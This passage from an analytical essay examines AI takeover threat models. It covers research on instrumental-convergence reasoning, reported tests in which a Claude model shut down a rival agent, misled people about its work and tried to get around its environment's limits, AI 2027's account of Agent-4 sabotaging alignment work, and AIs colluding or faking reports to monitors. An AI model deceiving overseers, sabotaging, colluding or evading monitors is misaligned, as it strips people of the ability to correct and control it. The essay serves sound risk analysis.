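The scoring covers the whole series, so the series counts as one episode where goals are concerned. Caring about what a later context achieves is therefore a within-episode goal, which training rewards. If developers lengthen episodes this way, they can deliberately extend how far ahead a model's goals reach, and defenders of the buildout story can explain long-range goals without tampering or deception.

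An episode can also simulate a long period in a short time, as Vending-Bench 2 does with a year of running a business. If developers rewarded agents for the profits of a simulated power company after thirty years, they would be rewarding patience over that whole period. It would be uncertain whether that patience would carry over to real years, and whether the agent would use it for any purposes other than its owner's. Even so, this looks like an easier way to produce a patient planner than either of Christiano's mechanisms, though the planner would not necessarily be hostile.

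Other research examines the amount of training rather than the length of tasks. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) studied OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small open model whose developers released copies from many points in its training. They gave 16 of these copies the same 76 prompts, on subjects such as avoiding shutdown, self-copying and hiding unwanted behaviour. A second AI judged whether each answer contained the kind of reasoning that instrumental convergence predicts.

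| Point in training | Answers with such reasoning |
|---|---|
| After imitating example answers | 25.0% |
| After learning from pairs of better and worse answers | 38.2% |
| After 200 steps of training by trial and reward | 46.1% |
| After 800 steps | 22.4% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

In the trial-and-reward stage, the model worked on problems whose answers a program can check, as in mathematics and coding. The figures fell to less than half their starting level, but they should have kept rising if rewarding success steadily made models seek power. Most of the earlier rise had come before this stage began. The figures for a larger model in the same family also fell, from 35.5% to 22.4%, between the first and last points.

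The result covers only two fairly small models, and a single answer changes the smaller model's figure by 1.3 percentage points. A second AI judge agreed with the first on 88% of the final model's answers but only 55% at the peak, so the height of the peak is doubtful. The test also measured what the model wrote rather than its goals, so a model that had learned to conceal its reasoning would show the same decline, although a model this small is unlikely to scheme. Alparslan and colleagues did not vary the length of the training tasks.

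Researchers could directly test whether training on longer tasks produces longer-range goals by training three copies of one model, one on hour-long tasks, one on day-long tasks and one on month-long tasks. They would then offer each copy a chance to lower its own score in return for some outcome after the task had ended. If longer tasks do produce longer-range goals, the copy trained on month-long tasks should accept worse scores for more distant outcomes than the other copies would. None of these studies makes that comparison.

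### Cheating on tests

There is much more evidence of AI misconduct than of long-range goals, and people can easily mistake one for the other. Cheating on a test can improve an agent's result on that test, so an agent can cheat without having any goal beyond it. A patient hostile planner would have a reason to avoid cheating where people might notice, since getting caught could lead to retraining. Frequent cheating therefore makes a model look less like the AI in the buildout story. A model that rarely cheats could still have a hidden aim, because honest models and careful schemers would both behave well on tests.

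Cheating does matter to Christiano's first mechanism, because it gives developers something to penalise. If the penalties made models honest, cheating should fall even where detection is unlikely. If they trained models to consider what people will discover, cheating should fall mainly where detection is likely. The overall rate of cheating could fall in either case, so it can't show which one happened.

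Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes misconduct in several tests. The company raised its rating of the risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to the Japanese technology site ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」*. In one test, several Claude agents shared a workspace and competed for resources and good evaluations, and Claude Mythos 5 shut down a competing agent. In other tests, Mythos 5 misled people about the quality of its work and tried to get around the limits of its environment.

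Shutting down a competitor is a clear case of removing an obstacle, as Soares predicted. But Anthropic designed these tests to bring out dangerous tendencies, and the competition was part of the task. The behaviour shows how far the model would go to succeed at that task, but it is little evidence of whether the model had goals that would outlast it.

METR also assessed the report. According to a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low. The risk could be low even if the models had long-range goals, because they might not be capable enough to act on them. In that case, the risk would rise if more capable successors shared those goals.

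## Versions of the story without one continuous planner

Even if the sceptic is right that no AI will hold one plan from the first robot factory to the final attack, a defender of the story can revise it in at least four ways. Each revision drops an assumption the sceptic doubted and adds a new one.

| Version | What it gives up | What it must assume instead |
|---|---|---|
| Late planner | A hostile planner during construction | A hostile long-range AI appears once the machines exist and gets control of them |
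| Chain of successors | One AI that lasts for years | Each AI can pass its aim to the next |
| Bargain | A single agent | Several hostile AIs can strike a deal and rely on one another to keep it |
| No turn | The planner and the betrayal | People lose control through shared failures or slow displacement, and cannot regain it |

Sceptics can answer that all of these versions give people more warning, or more chances to correct the problem, than a single patient planner would.

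### A planner that arrives late

Short-sighted systems could build a robot economy for ordinary profit, and a hostile AI with long-range goals might appear only when most of the machines were running. That AI would have a much shorter wait. With the earlier invented figures and a 20% yearly risk of losing the opportunity, a planner that waits one year succeeds 72% of the time, compared with about 10% for one that waits ten years.

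Companies could do much of the construction for profit, but they might not find all of the automation profitable. In their debate, Cotra and Lee agreed that building more chip plants would be profitable. Cotra expects demand for AI chips to exceed what TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, can supply within a year or two. But Lee asked whether a plant would run much faster without its workers. If it wouldn't, the owner would save only their wages. He suspects that machines already do most of the routine work and that the scarce people are those who can fix a particular machine at night. An AI that inherited plants still dependent on those people would not be self-sufficient.

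Nobody would have to plan the investment either. Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex essay *Ascended Economy?* describes a hypothetical economy in which investment funds run without people and own companies whose managers and workers are machines.

The late planner still has to get control of machines that belong to many owners. It could hack them, but it would be easier if the owners put it in charge. When a company upgrades the model that runs its plants, the new model gets control of everything the old one controlled. An AI in that position could take over with less ability than one that started with nothing outside a data centre.

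Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* gives a reason to doubt this order of events. It argues that cognitive work is easier to automate than physical work, so rapid industrial growth will probably begin after AI has transformed research. In that case, capable planners would exist before the robot economy, as they do in *AI 2027*.

This is a good objection to a story in which the ability to plan arrives late, but a weaker one if the hostile aim arrives late. Developers would keep replacing models after the factories were finished, and any new model might turn out to be hostile. If each model independently had a 5% chance of being hostile, the chance that at least one of ten would be is about 40%.

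People would get little warning of a planner that emerged late. The systems that built the factories would have behaved well because they had no hidden plan, so people could learn little from their record about the model that replaced them. But people would have years without a hostile AI. In that time, engineers could install manual shut-offs, keep each plant's controls separate, and use AI systems to check the work without being deliberately deceived. Owners could also refuse to give one new model control of everything. The sceptic is right that people would have chances to correct problems, provided that owners pay for precautions while nothing is going wrong.

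### A chain of successors

If a hostile aim passes from model to model, no single AI has to last. But small losses at each handover add up quickly, so this version depends on how reliably one AI can shape the next.

*AI 2027* describes one handover in detail. OpenBrain has Agent-4 design Agent-5, but Agent-4 at first knows as little as its makers about how to give an AI a chosen goal. It also has many conflicting drives and would have to decide which are its real goals. It puts off most of these questions by giving Agent-5 the single goal of protecting Agent-4, which requires loyalty but not a full copy of Agent-4's values. To instill this goal, Agent-4's copies study how tiny neural networks work, extend their methods to larger ones, and finally rewrite much of Agent-4's machinery as readable code.

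Gatlen doubts that Agent-4 could do this in the month the scenario allows. Gatlen's intuitive estimates are a 7.4% chance that Agent-4 would solve the problem well enough and a 21.3% chance that it would believe it had. On those figures, Agent-4 would be wrong at least 65% of the time when it thought it had succeeded.

An AI that understood this might not want a successor. Gatlen suggests that Agent-4 could stall by writing code only a little better than Agent-3's. It could also let a fault develop in Agent-5, report it, and propose research to fix it. Gatlen estimates a 58% chance of a delay of at least three months if Agent-4 did not trust its own methods. People would benefit from the delay, although a competitor's progress might eventually force Agent-4 to go ahead.

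An aim might also pass from one model to the next without anyone arranging it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that early choices about training data and rules can leave "foundational imprints" on later models, though he is writing about company policies and national regulation. A hostile disposition might spread in a similar way if developers trained each model partly on its predecessor's output, but the predecessor would not control which parts of that disposition survived.

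Each handover gives people a chance to look for sabotage. In *AI 2027*, Agent-3 discovers that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their performance on some alignment tasks, as if the noise had disrupted a deliberate effort to do the work badly. Tests of the copies' internal activity also suggest that they are thinking about deception and takeover. Gatlen thinks warnings could come even earlier, because weaker models would probably try to escape and companies might catch some of them.

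A chain of successors should therefore produce more warnings than a single AI that never needs replacing. Those warnings are most useful early in the chain, because by the time Agent-5 is running, its monitors are either obsolete or on its side, and it has designed much of the monitoring system. The sceptic's answer works only if people act on the warnings while they can still understand the research. In the scenario, OpenBrain's committee sees the evidence and carries on.

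### A bargain between rival AIs

Several hostile AIs could also act together without being one agent. *Tales of Takeover in CCF-World*, a post on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, considers how they might divide into factions. It draws on his conversations with Daniel Kokotajlo and others about a forecast in which AI progress is fast but has no sudden jump, so no single model gets far ahead.

Kokotajlo imagined three to ten companies able to train the largest models. If a model's deepest values come from its original training rather than later instructions, all instances of one company's model would form a natural faction. The factions might make treaties, as countries do. People would be at a disadvantage because they have billions of competing agendas. People would have more room to bargain if companies trained each copy so differently that the AI running a factory had different goals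 from the AI directing traffic. Kokotajlo thought deliberately encouraging such variety might help a little.

The AIs would need a reason to deal with one another and leave people out. While people can still do serious damage, an AI benefits from including them. Alexander expects people to lose this ability as AI systems take over the economy and perhaps the armed forces. He also describes a happier outcome, in which AIs with many different values find it useful to keep existing laws and markets, which also protect people. Kokotajlo gave something like this about a 5% chance of working.

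Thompson (2025) is more hopeful in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*. He applies economists' arguments about powerful rulers to superintelligence. For example, a ruler who takes a share of what people produce gains by leaving them able to produce more. In his model, a greedy superintelligence stops short of taking everything under "surprisingly weak conditions". But the ruler example applies least well at the end of a buildout, when machines can produce whatever the AI wants and people have little to offer it.

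#### Checking that the other side keeps its word

In *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese AIs solve the problem of trust by designing Consensus-1 together and letting it replace them both. The replacement happens in stages, and each stage makes cheating harder. If each side starts with 100 units of computing hardware, and one side breaks the deal when Consensus-1 runs on 30% of each side's hardware, the cheater has 70 units left against the 30 it has handed over and all 100 of its opponent's.

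The protection is weaker if one side starts with more hardware. A side that started with 300 units against 100 could break the deal and still have the larger force until it had handed over a third of its hardware. Gatlen raises a related problem, which is that if Agent-5 is much more capable than the Chinese AI, the Chinese AI cannot tell whether Agent-5 has hidden something in the joint design.

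Combining the two AIs' values might also take too long. Gatlen gives a 90% chance that Agent-5 would need more than a year to extract its values accurately and transfer them to another system. The AIs could instead agree to a lottery whose loser is deleted. Suppose a fight would destroy both AIs half the time, with Agent-5 winning 40% of the time and its rival 10%. A lottery that gave them 80% and 20% would double each AI's chance of surviving. But the loser would have to accept deletion, with no stronger third party to enforce it.

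The scenario avoids these difficulties by assuming that the AIs already know how to give a new AI exactly the goals they choose. The bargain and the chain of successors therefore both depend on this skill, and both stories become much less likely if it takes years to develop.

#### A chance that someone talks

Each additional conspirator could inform on the others. In Alexander's version of a deal with a hostile AI, an AI that confesses gets an amnesty and might receive its own data centre with free electricity. Researchers could then recall all other instances of its model and try to find out what went wrong in training. If three conspirators each had an independent one-in-ten chance of confessing, people would learn of the plot 27% of the time.

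Kokotajlo worried less about AIs refusing such a deal than about a frightened public breaking it, so he wanted someone important to set up a framework to guarantee it.

People might also watch the whole negotiation and misunderstand it. The treaty in *AI 2027* is public, and international monitors watch America replace its chips. They can confirm that the old AI is gone, but they can't confirm the new one's goals. A bargain gives people opportunities that a lone planner would not, but to use them, people need a credible offer to informers and a way to examine the goals of any jointly designed AI. Alexander expects "more fire alarms" in a world of competing factions, but he also expects the contest to last only three or four years.

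### Failures that spread without a plan

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes two ways people could lose control that do not depend on a single scheming AI. In the more sudden one, training happens to produce some systems that seek influence, and they do useful work because that is the best way to gain it. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack then disrupts a few automated systems. Their failures disrupt others, and the damage spreads until people cannot recover. At that point, the influence-seeking systems have more to gain by securing power in the aftermath than by continuing to cooperate.

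The earlier difficulty was that separate instances would need a signal to act at the same time. In this story, a blackout across a continent would be that signal, and no AI would have to choose the date or send a message. The story drops the common plan but keeps part of the treacherous turn, because individual systems behave well only while it benefits them.

A correlated failure could also happen without any influence-seeking. Imagine that a thousand power stations run on the same model, which misreads a rare fault in the grid and disconnects them all in one afternoon. The chip plants and repair depots stop too, and few people remember how to restart anything by hand. That could be a catastrophe, but it would not be a treacherous turn, because the model's earlier good behavior was not a response to being weak, and it did not disconnect the stations in order to gain anything.

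The difference affects which precautions people should take. A search for hidden aims would find nothing wrong with the power-station model, but using several different models and training staff to restart the grid would help. Operators could also run a drill by disconnecting one region on purpose. A system with an innocent flaw would probably fail the drill just as it would fail in an emergency, but an influence-seeking system might recognise the drill and pass.

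Christiano expects small failures along the way, such as an automated company that takes its customers' money and disappears. But he warns that people who handle small failures well may never see a medium-sized one, which would leave them with little evidence of the larger danger and little reason to pay for expensive precautions. For correlated failures, then, the sceptic can expect chances to test the system but can't rely on an obvious warning.

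### Getting what people measure

Christiano's slower story does not require influence-seeking systems. AI makes it much easier to achieve goals that people can measure quickly, and those goals differ from what people want. For example, a police force can reduce reported crime by preventing crime or by discouraging people from reporting it. At first, people notice such problems and choose better measures. As the economy becomes harder to understand, they need AI to help them do this too, and they have to judge its work by further measurements.

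There is already some evidence for the first stage. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current systems that write the expected answers directly into their code, train on the questions used to test them, or play down problems in their work. It finds this behaviour somewhat incoherent but increasingly consistent with a desire to score well. A desire to score well on each task is enough for Christiano's slow story, so the systems don't need to plan for the distant future.

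In 2021, Christiano described a more detailed version, set during a buildout in which AI designs factories, robots and power plants. People can no longer judge the designs, so they judge the results. One factory conspires with its auditors to report false profits. People respond with more cameras, better audits and penalties for fraud discovered later, and these measures work for a long time. Drones threaten cities until AI-designed regulations make attacks traceable. Meanwhile, people become richer and healthier.

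Eventually the systems that detect problems fail all at once. Machines take over the sensors and data centres, feed them good news permanently, and stop or kill anyone who interferes. The machines have sought good reports from the beginning, as their training encouraged, and faking all of them has finally become the easiest way to get them, though the sudden ending looks much like a treacherous turn. Christiano also imagines the machines competing constantly in ordinary ways, as the marketing systems of two burger chains would, rather than all being on one side.

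One reader asked why no inspection system would earn a reward by exposing the scheme. Christiano replied that AI could explain any danger people were able to understand, so the scheme would have to depend on events people could not follow even with help. In the story, people have also heard so many false alarms that they ignore the real ones. Christiano considered the story more pessimistic than what he expected to happen, mainly because he thought people would have more time to work on the problem and would make more progress.

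### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) also removes the sudden ending from the story. It argues that people could permanently lose control even if every AI did what its owner asked. Economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because they need people's work. Consumer spending is about 70% of the American economy, and about 60% of national output has gone to workers for over a century. A government needs taxpayers, and even a dictator needs soldiers who will obey.

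If AI replaces the workers, officials and soldiers, institutions no longer need people's work and lose that reason to look after them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue and can ignore their citizens. People might remain comfortable for a time on investments or government payments. In the worst case, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy until people could not afford to live.

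People could lose control gradually during a buildout. A mining company replaces its drivers with AI, a utility replaces its engineers, and a ministry lets AI approve the permits for both. Each decision saves money, and nobody has to hide anything. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents, with no single defining event. A treacherous turn requires an AI that changes its behaviour when it expects to win, but in this scenario no AI has to change its behaviour.

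A defender who turns to this story therefore concedes part of the objection. The sceptic doubted that anyone would build a patient planner with a hidden aim, and gradual disempowerment is no evidence that anyone will. The defender can still argue that a buildout is dangerous, because people would depend on machines that no longer needed them. Slow loss of control could also end in violence. One commenter on Christiano's 2019 essay complained that readers thought his stories ruled out robot armies, even though automated forces could still seize people's property.

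#### Whether people would push back

Displacement of this kind would be visible. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of economic output, how much money it spends without supervision, and the fraction of major company decisions it makes. They doubt that noticing the displacement would be enough. Companies that profit from replacing people can use the money to influence laws and public opinion, and countries that hold back may fall behind their rivals. Some remedies also create new weaknesses. If the state supports everyone who has lost a job, people depend on the state when it no longer needs their taxes.

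Jedlička thinks this account treats people as far too passive. In his view, it includes the feedback that would speed up disempowerment but not the feedback that would slow it down. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on AI. Many of the workers AI now threatens are highly skilled and may be better at organising. He also expects countries to differ, and thinks Europe's stronger worker protections may soften the shock there.

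His examples are good evidence that people would resist, but weaker evidence that they would succeed. He acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. He also thinks that people whose incomes depend on AI could form a powerful group to defend it, though he finds it equally plausible that those who lose out will organise against it. Resistance also loses force as a buildout proceeds, because a strike cannot close a chip plant that runs without workers. The sceptic is right that gradual disempowerment gives the most warning of any version, but people would have to act on that warning while their work still gave them bargaining power.
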